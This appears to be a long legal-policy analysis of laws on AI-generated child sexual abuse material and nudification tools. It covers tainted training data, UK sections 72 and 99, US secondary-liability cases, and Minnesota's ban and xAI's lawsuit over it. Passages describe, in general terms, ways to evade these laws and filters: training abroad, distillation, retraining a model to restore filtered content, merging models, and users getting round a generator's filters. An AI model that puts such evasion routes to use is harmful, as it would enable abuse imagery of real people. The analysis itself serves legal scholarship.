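| Premise | General model whose web data included some CSAM | Adapter trained on one victim's abuse images | Model trained only on lawful images |
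|---|---|---|---|
| Someone trained on real abuse | True, but often hard to prove | True | False |
| The picture depends on it | Perhaps slightly | Strongly | No |
| The picture harms those children | Hard to show unless one is recognizable | Usually clear | No |

The argument is strongest when an offender trains an adapter on a survivor's abuse photographs to make new images of her, because circulating the new images prolongs the original harm. But she will usually be recognizable in them. In that case, federal law already covers the images under section 2256(8)(C), and the prosecutor does not need the argument.

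The third premise is the difficult one for a general model. Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media, says that CSAM in the training data does not necessarily influence a model's output "drastically" beyond what the model could produce by combining the concepts of sexual activity and children. The report says some influence is likely, and that repeated copies of the same image are a particular concern because they reinforce the appearance of specific victims. This supports a claim by those victims better than it supports a ban on every sexual picture of a child that the model produces.

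A model trained only on lawful images, such as family photographs and adult pornography, might still be able to produce realistic CSAM. In that case the second premise is false, so the argument does not apply, even though the picture may be just as realistic and just as useful to an offender. Two people could have identical files, only one of which was illegal, because they had used different models. A jury could not tell which file was illegal without the developers' records.

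Supporters could extend the argument to say that the model also exploits the children in the family photographs, who have a real interest in not contributing to sexual images. But the same photographs contribute just as remotely when the model draws a child for a birthday card. Supporters would also have to explain why a child suffers the kind of harm described in *Ferber* when nobody can recognize her and she was one of perhaps 50 million children in the data.

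The argument from tainted training could therefore justify banning AI-generated CSAM in some cases, but not in general. It also creates weak incentives, because a developer could avoid such a ban by cleaning the dataset, which is worth doing, and still release a model with much the same ability.

### Whether illegality passes into the weights

A model's weights are usually far too small to store every training picture. But models memorize some pictures, especially those that appear many times in the training data, and researchers have recovered near-copies from Stable Diffusion. Two copyright decisions from November 2025 show why it matters whether a model has memorized its training data.

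In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a picture agency sued in London over the use of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about outputs, after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. Its remaining copyright argument was that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the country. The High Court accepted that something intangible can be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not one, because they did not store or reproduce the photographs. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

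A week after the London decision, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. The case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Simple prompts had produced the lyrics almost word for word, and the court concluded that OpenAI's models had memorized them. It held that the memorized lyrics were copies under German copyright law, even though they existed only as numbers spread through the models' weights, and that the exception for text and data mining did not cover them. OpenAI said it disagreed with the judgment, which was open to appeal.

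The two courts applied different laws and may well disagree about what a copy is. The facts also differed, since the London judge found that the model in that case held no copies and the Munich court found that the model in its case did. Neither court decided that a model is unlawful just because its developer trained it on material without permission. On that approach, training data makes the weights unlawful only if they contain a copy of a particular work, and its general influence on them isn't enough.

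CSAM law could lead to a similar result. The federal definition of a visual depiction includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image," and English law has nearly the same wording for photographs. Both were written for ordinary image files, but a prosecutor could argue that these definitions cover a model from which someone can recover a known abuse photograph. If the ability to produce some illegal image were enough, the definitions would also cover models that have this ability but were trained only on lawful images. Possession law would then regulate models by their capabilities, even though no legislature had chosen that test.

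### Orders to delete a model

A regulator can sometimes have a model destroyed without showing that it contains copies of its training data. In 2021 the FTC settled a case alleging that Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and any facial-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. A year later, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

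The reasoning is that a company should not keep the benefit of data it had no right to use. Otherwise it could train a model on that data, delete only the data when a regulator objected, and be better off than a competitor that had asked permission. The FTC does not have to show what any one photograph contributed, which nobody can measure reliably in a large model.

Both orders came from settlements, so they do not show how a court would rule if a company fought one. They also involved companies that had collected the data themselves for fairly specialized products. If only a few hundred of the billions of pictures used to train a general model were illegal, a judge might hesitate to order the destruction of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, particularly if the developer had tried to remove the illegal pictures.

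A deletion order may come too late for open-weight models. After LAION cleaned its dataset, Thiel called for the withdrawal of the "tainted models" still in circulation, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway ML withdrew an older version of Stable Diffusion that week, more than eight months after the audit, but anyone who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

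### How developers and users can avoid these laws

The main loophole is that a model can combine lawful pictures into a harmful one, which some plaintiffs underestimate. A woman suing xAI over a bikini picture that Grok made from her photograph alleged that Grok could not have produced such deepfakes if xAI had removed sexual and abusive content from its training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. Such a filter would probably leave in millions of ordinary beach photographs, which are enough to teach a model what a bikini looks like. Grok took the woman's likeness from the photograph of her.

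Synthetic data create a different gap. If a developer trains on pictures from an existing generator, the new dataset need not contain any photographs of real children, and the PROACTIV bill would not cover it because nobody scraped it. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another, creates a similar gap. The developer of the new model can truthfully say that it never held the original pictures, even if the earlier model learned from them. A law could require developers to trace their data back through earlier models, but each step would depend on another company's records.

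Users can also retrain a model to restore what filtering removed, as Creţu and colleagues did. A user who does this may break a possession law or commit Texas's new training offense, but the original developer has still complied with the law. Developers can also avoid these laws by training abroad, a problem Getty encountered.

### Who can prove what was in the data

Thiel could audit LAION-5B because LAION had published it. Commercial developers rarely publish their datasets. LAION was the most open organization in the field and got the worst publicity as a result, so other developers may have concluded that secrecy is safer. When The Register asked Stability AI whether the part of LAION-5B it had used contained CSAM, a spokesperson did not answer the question but said that the part was a filtered subset.

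In a lawsuit filed on August 26, 2026, an abuse survivor suing as Jane Doe alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of her childhood abuse and that Grok then generated new ones of her, according to Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images*. She also alleges that xAI feeds Grok's output back into training, which would let the images keep influencing Grok after they are deleted. But Ars Technica noted that the complaint gives little detail about the training claim. Doe can show that the photographs exist and perhaps that Grok's pictures look like her, but only xAI's records can establish whether it trained on the photographs, and she will probably need a court order to see them.

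LAION's cleanup suggests a practical solution. A legislature could require developers to keep the hash and source address of every training picture, and let a child-protection organization compare the hashes with its lists. The developer would not have to reveal its dataset, and nobody would have to look at the images. The comparison would miss pictures that no organization has catalogued and would not help with synthetic data. But it would be far more useful than a public summary for answering the question in Doe's case, if the developer had kept honest records.

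### What the people in the pictures gain

Survivors have reasons to want their photographs removed from a dataset even if the model would be just as capable without them. Each download of the dataset makes another copy of the abuse images, and repeated copies in the training data make a model more likely to reproduce a victim's face. Audits can also lead to removals at the source. Thiel's team reported the web addresses it found to child-protection organizations, and the Canadian charity got the NudeNet pictures removed from the site that distributed them.

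A successful claim could also bring compensation. Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) reports that Doe is seeking damages for everyone whose abuse images xAI allegedly used, and an order to destroy the abusive material Grok has generated. A survivor in her position would have a grievance even if Grok had never produced a picture of her, because a company would have copied photographs of her abuse to build a product.

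A girl whose classmate uploads her school photograph to an image editor gains much less from laws on training data, because her photograph was probably never in that data. "Used in creating" wording can help her because it also covers the photograph he uploaded, but only after he has made the image. To protect her before then, a legislature has to regulate the editor itself.

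## Laws that ban tools by their purpose

In 2026, the British Parliament created two offenses that apply to the software itself. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers tools for making child sexual abuse material, and section 99 covers tools for making fake intimate images of adults. Both offenses depend on the tool's purpose, so a prosecutor can bring a case before anyone has used the tool on a victim.

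| | Section 72 | Section 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | CSAM, including some drawings | Realistic intimate images of a real adult |
| Conduct | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering the tool | Making, adapting, supplying or offering the tool |
| Link to the images | Someone made or adapted the tool for creating them | A reasonable person would think the accused made or supplied the tool for creating them |
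| Main defense | The accused did not know what the tool was and had no cause to suspect it (possession and supply only) | The accused took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use |
| Maximum sentence | Five years | Three years |
| Status | Not in force in late August 2026 | In force since June 29, 2026 |

### Tools made for CSAM

Under section 72, it is an offense to make or adapt a "thing" for creating CSAM or helping someone create it. The thing can be a program, a file or an online service. The government added services to the wording on March 2, 2026. Hansard's *Report (2nd Day)* records that in the House of Lords that day, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones welcomed the change because modern AI often runs in the cloud instead of on a user's hard drive.

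Possessing such a tool is also an offense, even for someone who doesn't plan to use it. A person who downloads an adapter trained to produce CSAM can be guilty without ever generating an image. They have a defense if they can prove that they did not know what the file was and had no cause to suspect it, or that someone sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The adapter's maker cannot use either defense, presumably because they know what they made it for.

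Police, the intelligence services and the regulator Ofcom have their own defenses, and a separate provision protects authorized people who test models for this ability. A website that stores its users' files is not liable if it did not know that one of them was a prohibited tool and removes it promptly once it finds out. This exemption matters to sites for sharing adapters, which host far more files than their staff can examine. The government also removed a defense that victims of slavery can normally use when someone has forced them to commit a crime. Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill (Seventh sitting)* (2025) records that the minister Jess Phillips proposed this at an early stage of the bill.

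Under Part 5 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offense is slightly narrower in Scotland, where it covers only tools for making photographs and images that look like photographs. In the rest of the United Kingdom, it also covers tools for making the cartoons and other drawings that the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 prohibits.

Section 72 does not specify whether generating CSAM must be a tool's only purpose. In the Lords debate, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson said the offense targeted models "designed specifically" to generate CSAM. The crossbench peer Baroness Kidron said the government had limited it to files "deliberately and exclusively" created for that purpose. None of these adverbs is in the statute. As worded, section 72 could cover a man who makes a model for both lawful adult pornography and CSAM, since CSAM is one of the uses he made it for.

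### Tools for intimate images of adults

Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a tool's purpose depends on whether a reasonable person, "having regard to all the circumstances," would consider that the accused made or supplied it for creating intimate images of people. The prosecutor does not have to prove what the maker was thinking, which is hard to show directly. A company that privately hopes for lawful customers can therefore be guilty if everything about its product suggests that it was made for creating such images.

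This is a strict liability offense, according to the Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Sixth Supplementary ECHR memorandum* (2026), which assesses whether the offense is compatible with human rights law. The prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused made, adapted, supplied or offered the tool, and that a reasonable person would think it had the purpose described. The accused can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent anyone from using the tool to make intimate images without consent.

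The accused has to prove this defense because the accused has the evidence, such as which filters a company installed and what its tests found. The two departments argue that making prosecutors prove the absence of reasonable steps would significantly limit their ability to bring cases. By contrast, Jane Doe's claim that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse depends on records that only xAI holds. The shift in the burden helps a prosecutor only after the first stage, because the company doesn't have to explain its safeguards unless the jury is sure that the tool was for intimate images.

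"All reasonable steps" is a demanding standard, because a company that screens prompts but ignores complaints could fail it if answering complaints would also have been reasonable. The act does not list the steps, and it is not yet clear how much a court will expect of a small developer compared with a large one. The Home Office published guidance for the police on the offense, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on October 15, more than three months after the offense took effect. The guidance is non-statutory, so courts do not have to follow it.

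If a company commits the offense, a director or manager who consented to it, or knowingly let it happen, is guilty too. Both offenses also apply to what British nationals and companies do abroad. A foreign developer might commit the offense by supplying customers in England, but enforcement would be harder because police would have to arrest its managers or find assets in the country.

### Why consent does not take a tool outside section 99

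An adult may lawfully make a nude picture of herself with AI or agree to let someone else make one, but section 99 also covers tools for making such pictures. Hanson and Levitt (2026) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the offense would cover all generators of intimate images, whether or not people use them with consent.

The ministers did not explain this choice in the letter, but the law would have been easy to evade if prosecutors had to prove that a tool was for non-consensual images. People consent to particular pictures, so nobody can tell from the software whether its future subjects will agree. Any seller could have put "use only with permission" in its terms and argued that the tool had a lawful purpose. Under section 99, the seller has to show that it took steps to ensure that the people pictured had given permission.

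This approach burdens some ordinary businesses. Under English law, a person wearing only underwear can be in an intimate state. Suppose a lingerie shop offers a virtual fitting room, where a customer uploads a photograph and sees herself in the shop's products. The shop has supplied a tool for creating intimate images of people, so it probably needs the defense. It could ask each customer to take a live picture with her phone, and refuse to continue if the face does not match the photograph. A shop that accepted photographs without checking them would be at some risk, even if no customer ever misused the service.

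The offense in section 99 also does not cover an ordinary camera, even one used to take nude photographs, or a generator that produces only invented adults. According to the solicitor Holder's summary of the definition, the image must look like a photograph or film of a particular person without simply being one. A camera takes actual photographs, and the generator's pictures do not show a real person.

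The legal status of the images explains most of the differences between the two offenses. Making or possessing CSAM is illegal in England, so a tool made for it has no legitimate private use, and Parliament could ban possession without criminalizing innocent owners. A ban on possessing nudification tools would have applied to a woman who keeps one on her phone to make pictures of herself. Hanson and Levitt also said the nudification offense was meant for the people and companies that design, supply and profit from the tools. A man who uses one on a colleague commits the separate offense of creating the image.

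For the same reason, section 72 has no defense for taking reasonable steps. A filter can make an intimate-image tool acceptable by limiting it to images of people who consent, but no version of a tool made to produce CSAM is acceptable.

### Weapons, fraud kits and hacking tools

English law has long had to deal with objects that have both lawful and unlawful uses. The Prevention of Crime Act 1953 makes it an offense to carry an offensive weapon in public without a lawful reason. An article can be an offensive weapon in any of these ways:

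- Someone made it for causing injury, such as a flick knife.
- Someone adapted it for causing injury, such as a bottle broken to give it a sharp edge.
- The person carrying it intends to injure somebody with it, which can make a weapon of a hammer or a kitchen knife.

Section 72 takes the words "made or adapted" from the first two definitions but leaves out the third. The weapons law would cover a hammer if someone set out to attack a person with it, but section 72 does not clearly cover an ordinary image generator that a man keeps on his laptop intending to make CSAM, because nobody made or adapted it for that purpose. He becomes liable when he makes an image or starts to adapt the program.

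The Fraud Act 2006 moved further from physical objects by defining "article" to include programs and data. The Act makes it an offense to make or supply an article knowing that it is designed or adapted for fraud, or intending it to be used for fraud. The intent test can cover ordinary equipment, such as a card printer.

Hacking tools are a closer parallel to image generators, because criminals may look for weaknesses in a network with the same program that its owner uses to find and repair them. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2006, makes it an offence to make or supply a tool intending someone to commit a computer crime with it, or to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" for such a crime. Security researchers objected to the second part because anyone who publishes a useful testing program can expect some criminals to download it. The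 CPS responded with guidance that prosecutors should consider whether the tool was developed mainly for crime, whether it is widely sold through legitimate channels, and how many people use it lawfully.

Section 72's narrower wording protects people who supply general image models. If Parliament had copied the wording about likely use, a company could have risked prosecution for continuing to supply a general image generator after learning that people regularly made CSAM with it. So could a volunteer who published an open-weight model after reading news reports of such misuse.

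### Video recorders and file sharing

American courts have drawn a similar line in civil copyright cases about whether a company is liable when customers use its product to copy films and music. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued over the Betamax video recorder. Most owners recorded television programs to watch later, which the Supreme Court considered lawful. The court held, by five votes to four, that selling copying equipment does not make a company liable if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses," even if the company knows that some buyers will infringe. The court borrowed this rule from patent law, which makes sellers liable for components "especially made or especially adapted" for infringement but not for ordinary goods with other uses.

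A general image generator would easily pass the *Sony* test. A generator used mostly for unlawful purposes might also pass, because the test requires only that the lawful uses be substantial.

*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) limited that protection. Grokster distributed file-sharing software that people used mostly to copy music and films illegally, although it also had lawful uses. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement, as shown by clear statements or other active steps. The court cited evidence that Grokster had tried to attract former users of Napster, a music service that courts had shut down for copyright infringement, that it earned more from advertising as use grew, and that it had made no effort to develop a filter for infringing files. The court added that the lack of a filter would not have been enough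 without other evidence of intent.

In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), record companies sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers they had repeatedly reported for piracy. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. It held that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that knowing some customers will infringe is not enough. A plaintiff can show intent by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

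These decisions do not govern sexual images, and a legislature can set a stricter rule for conduct that does more harm than copying a song. They still help show what a purpose test requires of a supplier. Under *Grokster* and *Cox*, a company that knows about misuse and does nothing may avoid liability as long as it does not promote the misuse. Under section 99, the same inaction would defeat the company's defense, but the company would need a defense only if its tool was for intimate images.

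### "Sole intent" in Texas and "primary purpose" in Tennessee

A purpose test covers fewer tools if the unlawful purpose must be the only one. Texas's H.B. 149, a general AI statute that took effect in January 2026, bans developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes. Someone who develops a nudification tool and also intends it for ordinary photo editing can argue that the unlawful use was not their sole intent. A court might treat the second use as a pretense, but the attorney general, who enforces the law, would have to prove that.

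The same facts would be easier to prosecute in England. Section 72 does not require the prohibited use to be the only purpose, and under section 99 the developer's actual intention does not matter. Texas also gives the developer 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue. This makes less sense for a company whose sole intent was to produce CSAM than for one that overlooked a rule.

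Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 takes a middle position. Its sponsors mainly wanted to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices, but it also covers pictures. A person can sue someone who distributes a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce an individual's voice or likeness without authorization. A minor lawful use might defeat such a claim in Texas, but it does not in Tennessee. Distributors of a general image generator are probably safe from these suits because the tool has many other uses.

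The words "or function" may extend the act to tools whose makers had another purpose. Suppose a student trains an adapter on a singer's voice as a technical exercise and puts it online. The student made it to learn, but its only function is to copy that voice. A service that can copy any voice from a short recording is harder to classify. Its main function is clearly to copy voices, but whether a copy is authorized depends on whose recording the customer uploads. Section 99 deals with the same difficulty by requiring the supplier to prove that it took steps to secure consent.

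### The general-purpose gap

None of these tests clearly covers a company that builds a general image generator, knows that users can make CSAM with it, and fails to stop them. The company built its product to draw pictures of anything, and the generator can draw prohibited ones by combining ordinary concepts, even if no engineer intended that.

This was the main argument on March 2, 2026, when Kidron proposed Amendment 209 to what was then the Crime and Policing Bill. According to Hansard, she welcomed the new offense but said it was "so narrow that it does not cover most service providers." Lord Russell of Liverpool called tools designed mainly for CSAM "the tip of the iceberg" and said all the others were doing the damage. Several speakers cited Grok, a general assistant, as an example.

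The amendment would have left section 72 as it was and added a duty to look for risks:

- Any provider of an online service, including a large language model, would have to assess how likely it was that people would use the service to create CSAM.
- A provider that found a risk would have two working days to report it. Services under the Online Safety Act would report to Ofcom, and all others to the National Crime Agency.
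- The provider would have 14 days to agree on steps to reduce the risk.
- Ofcom could use its existing powers against a provider that failed to act. A provider outside the Online Safety Act would commit an offense, with a penalty of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

This duty would have applied whatever a tool's purpose, and is closer to a safeguard test than to section 72. Lord Pannick, a leading barrister, pointed out that a legal duty to assess the risk would also greatly strengthen parents' claims if they sued a provider over images of their children. The assessment itself could become evidence, since it would record what the provider knew and when.

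The Conservative spokesman, Lord Davies of Gower, supported the aim but asked what standard the assessments would have to meet and what would happen if one was superficial. The lack of a standard was a serious weakness in the draft, because the duties to report and to act began only when a provider identified a risk. A provider that tested carefully would therefore take on more obligations than one that tested superficially. But almost any honest test of a capable image generator would find some risk, so the National Crime Agency might have received a report from every developer. Kidron replied to Davies that Parliament often creates a duty and leaves the regulator to write the detailed guidance.

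Hanson conceded that the government had not yet done enough in the bill, but asked Kidron to withdraw the amendment. He argued that it would duplicate the Online Safety Act and create legal uncertainty, and that the police should spend their resources on arresting offenders and protecting children. At an earlier stage, he had said it would place "unmanageable and unnecessary" burdens on the two agencies. He instead offered an amendment, tabled by the government that day, that would let ministers extend the Online Safety Act by regulation to generative AI services it did not yet cover, such as chatbots. He also pointed to the new defense for testers, which lets companies look for the problem without breaking the law.

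In her opening speech, Kidron had already dismissed the testing defense as "permission, not obligation." She then replied that officials had told her that afternoon that the government's amendment would apply only to chatbots. Hanson did not directly confirm or deny this, but he described the amendment as covering generative AI services more widely. The Lords rejected Amendment 209 by 145 votes to 121.

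The final act follows the government's plan. AI chatbots are "set to be brought into scope" of the rules on illegal content, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The protection therefore depends on regulations that ministers still had to make after the act became law. Even broad regulations would leave a gap, because the Online Safety Act regulates services. A person who runs an open-weight image model at home is not using a service, and the developer who published the model may no longer be providing one.

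Two other offenses in the act come close to filling the gap but don't. Under section 77, someone who provides an internet service "with the intention of facilitating" child sexual exploitation can go to prison for up to ten years. A company that is merely careless about its image generator has no such intention. Section 75 makes it an offense to possess advice on how to create CSAM, which could include instructions for getting a general model to produce it. That offense would apply to the person who has the instructions, not to the company that supplied the model. Neither section was in force in late August 2026.

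There is a reasonable case for the narrow offense. Section 72 carries up to five years in prison and covers possession. If it applied to every model that could produce CSAM, anyone with a copy of Stable Diffusion might be a criminal, including artists and researchers who test filters. Kidron's proposal avoided that result by regulating providers instead of banning their models. The government's objection that her proposal would overlap with other rules is much weaker if, as Kidron said, nobody could tell her whether those rules covered general models.

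### An adapter, a merged model and a neutral name

Section 72 fits adapters better than any other kind of tool. General models are made for everyone, but a person who trains an adapter has chosen its subject and usually leaves evidence of the choice. The training pictures, captions, file name and early test results may still be on the computer. The purpose is hard to deny if the pictures are CSAM, and the captions and tests may reveal it even if the pictures are ordinary photographs of children. The words "facilitating the creation" probably cover an adapter even though it does nothing until someone adds it to a full model.

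Purpose is much harder to establish for an adapter that reproduces only a woman's face. Suppose a man trains one on pictures of a colleague. If he posts it on a forum for fake nudes, a reasonable person would conclude that he supplied it for making intimate images, and section 99 applies. That conclusion is less obvious if he posts the same file on a general art site. Another user might then combine it with an adapter for drawing nude bodies, whose maker used pictures of consenting models, to create a tool for making nude pictures of the colleague. Each maker can say that their file had an innocent use. The user who combines the files has the clearest liability if he shares the result, but he may keep it to himself, and section 99 has no possession offense.

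Hobbyists also merge models, blending the weights of two or more into a new file. Someone might blend a model for adult pornography with one that draws youthful faces well, and publish the result as a tool for realistic portraits. The merged model may be able to produce CSAM although neither original was made for it. Whether section 72 applies depends on why the person merged them. The file alone will rarely show the reason, but messages to other users or a set of test images might.

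Suppose that one of the original files was made for CSAM and the hobbyist did not know. Merging the files for another purpose does not fit the offense of making a tool for CSAM. But Section 72 does not define when a prohibited tool stops being one, and a prosecutor could argue that the new file still contains a tool made for CSAM and charge the hobbyist with possession or supply. The hobbyist would have to prove that they had no cause to suspect this. After several rounds of merging by strangers, that may well be true, and the tool's original purpose may also have little to do with what the latest file can do.

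Courts can consider more than a tool's name. If a company renames its nudification app "Photo Studio," a court applying section 99 can look at all the circumstances, including where the company advertises, what customers pay extra for, and whether the app returns nude pictures without being asked for them. A prosecutor under section 72 can use similar evidence to show what the maker intended. Even an accurate name is not conclusive, since a company can supply a real photo editor and still promote it on a site for fake nudes.

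These laws are harder to apply to a photo editor that is popular for removing strangers from holiday pictures but has no nudity filter and undresses people just as well. Its developer knows that some customers use it this way but has never advertised it. A prosecutor could argue that continuing to supply the editor with that knowledge is one of the circumstances a reasonable person would consider. The developer would reply that most customers use it for something else, and it would have a good chance of acquittal under either offense. If someone uploads a classmate's photograph to this editor, the classmate is no better protected than if purpose-built nudification apps were legal.

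## Minnesota's ban on tools that can nudify

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, usually called House File 1606, regulates tools by what they can do rather than by their intended use. A developer that made and advertised a photo editor for holiday pictures could be liable as soon as one customer used it to make a fake nude image of a classmate. The state House passed the act 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026). The act took effect on August 1, 2026. Two months later, a federal appeals court put it on hold at xAI's request.

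### What the act forbids

A person who "owns or controls" a website, app, program or other service must not:

- allow a user to access, download or use it to nudify an image or video; or
- nudify an image or video on behalf of a user.

These words cover xAI and a business that runs a website on someone else's model. They may also cover the developer of an open-weight model, who often still owns the software but no longer controls the copies. It is less clear whether they cover app stores. The bill's chief author complained that nudification apps were in nearly every app store, but a store only supplies the app that does the nudifying.

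Under the ban, to nudify is to alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that "an original unaltered image" of that person did not show. The result must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to the identifiable person. A person is identifiable if anyone, including the person shown, can recognize them in the image, or if personal information displayed with it identifies them, so a picture of a headless body can qualify if a name appears beside it.

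The intimate parts are the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. Because ordinary swimwear leaves the inner thigh bare, a tool that turns a picture of a clothed woman into a realistic bikini picture nudifies her under the act. The Minnesota Attorney General reads the act in a similar way, and gives the example of a tool that alters a picture of a fully clothed person to show them in a Speedo. The definition would cover many of the bikini pictures that Grok produced in January 2026, which the English creation offense and the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* mostly do not cover.

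The definition fits photo editors better than programs that work from text alone. If a user types a celebrity's name and uploads nothing, the company could argue that there was no original image. The state could point to the act's phrase "altered or generated" and reply that "generated" would add little if the act covered only edits.

The act also bans advertising or promoting a service that nudifies, even if the advertisement does not mention nudity. The ban applies to everyone, not just the service's owner. Read literally, it could cover a teacher who recommends an image generator for making coloring pages, if the generator can also nudify. A court would probably look for a narrower reading.

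A person shown in a nudified image can sue the company for up to three times their actual losses, as well as punitive damages, legal fees and a court order. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The penalties go into an account for victims of crime, according to *Nudification technology*, a summary for the state House (Davis and Pampuch, 2026). The user who typed the request pays nothing under this act, though other laws may apply to them.

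### Consent, intent and precautions

The act does not mention consent, so a company is liable even if the woman in the picture asked for the nude image. The state does not have to prove that the company intended the tool to be used this way or knew that it was. Unlike section 99 in England, the act has no defense for a company that took all reasonable steps.

A company with strong filters could still argue that it did not "allow" what it tried to prevent. That argument might help a developer whose program runs on the customer's own computer. It is less useful to a company that hosts a generator, because the second prohibition does not contain the word "allow". If the company's servers produce the picture, the company has arguably nudified it on the user's behalf, however good its filters are.

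The act also has no exemption for testing. Companies need to test whether their filters work, but an employee who tries to get past them may also count as a "user". Britain wrote a separate defense for authorized testers to avoid this problem.

### Capability, plus at least one use

A pure capability test would ban a tool that could nudify even if nobody had ever used it that way. House File 1606 comes close to such a test, but its $500,000 penalty applies to each access, download or use, so the state must show at least one. A victim can sue only over an actual image. It is unclear whether visiting a site counts as an unlawful "access" if the visitor tries to nudify a picture and fails.

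In practice the difference is small. The act sets no minimum success rate, so a generator that blocks 9,999 of 10,000 attempts has still produced a nudified image. Proof is also easy to obtain, because consent is no defense. An investigator could upload a clothed photograph of a willing colleague and keep the result as evidence, without needing a victim or the company's training records or emails.

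### Tools that require skill

House File 1606 exempts a service that requires the user's "technical skill" to nudify an image, which it defines as a substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment in directing, shaping or controlling the output. Without the exemption, the act might ban any program with a paintbrush tool. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026), filed in July, describes the act's targets as tools that automate the making of images.

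The best argument for this line is that automation lets one person harm many others quickly. Three women told a House committee that a man they knew and trusted had nudified pictures of them, and one said he had done the same to more than 80 others. Another, Molly Kelly, testified that a 12-year-old could photograph a classmate and make a pornographic fake while walking between classes. But the exemption leaves some of the harm outside the act, because a victim is just as humiliated when an expert makes the fake.

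A traditional photo editor easily qualifies for the exemption because painting a convincing body by hand takes practice. The attorney general's August brief cites Photoshop as a lawful alternative to Grok. But many photo editors now include a feature that fills in part of a picture from a typed description. If that feature will draw a naked body, using the program to nudify no longer requires skill, even if the rest of the program takes months to learn. The company would have to block nudity in that feature to be reasonably sure of keeping the exemption.

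The exemption is harder to apply to an open-weight model run at home. Installing the model may take technical knowledge, but the act counts only skill in controlling the output, and a typed sentence may be enough once the model is running. Someone who adjusts many settings and reworks parts of the picture has a better claim to have used skill. In either case, a person who runs the model only for himself is probably not liable, because he isn't allowing anyone else to use it. The exemption matters more to the people who supplied the software. A developer who published only the weights could argue that a novice can't use them, but a hobbyist who offers the same weights with a one-click interface probably couldn't.

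The exemption will also shrink as software gets easier to use. A program that took a specialist an hour to operate in 2022 may now have a simple menu, and an AI agent may be able to operate the complicated version on a user's instructions. Because the exemption depends on whether the tool *requires* skill, a developer could lose the exemption when somebody else publishes an easier way to use its product.

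A company could try to use its own filters to qualify. If only a very determined and knowledgeable user can get a nude picture out of Grok, xAI might argue that Grok requires technical skill to nudify. If that argument succeeded, precautions would affect whether the ban applies, which they otherwise don't. The state would answer that evading a filter is not the same as having artistic control over a picture, and the argument would fail anyway once someone shared a method that others could copy.

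### xAI's lawsuit

On July 27, 2026, five days before the act took effect, xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, in federal court. Two days later, it asked for an emergency order to stop him from enforcing the act against it. Judge Donovan Frank denied the request on July 31. He wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) that xAI's wait of nearly three months after the governor signed the bill suggested that any harm was not immediate.

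Frank then considered a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement during the case. On August 18, the day before the hearing, the US Department of Justice filed a statement that generally supported xAI's challenge. The department argued that Minnesota's act went further than federal law but took no position on the injunction, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*.

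On September 4 Frank refused again. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm a court could not put right later, and again criticized the delay. He also found that the public interest strongly favored the state. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that he called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later in the case. xAI appealed the same day.

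By then, xAI had changed Grok for users in Minnesota. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI said it had disabled nudification there, and that its moderation of image-editing prompts from Minnesota users had risen by more than 10%. This is some evidence that the act worked while it was in force, since xAI already had a rule against nudifying real people and tightened its product only in the state that threatened penalties. But the 10% figure doesn't separate requests for nude pictures from harmless requests that the stricter filter also caught, so it could equally support xAI's complaint that the act suppresses lawful images.

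The changes also hurt xAI in court. The state argued that because xAI could switch off the feature for one state, it faced only a modest financial loss. In its appeal, xAI disputed that it had been slow to sue and said Grok Imagine had "rigorous protections" against sexualized images of real people, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

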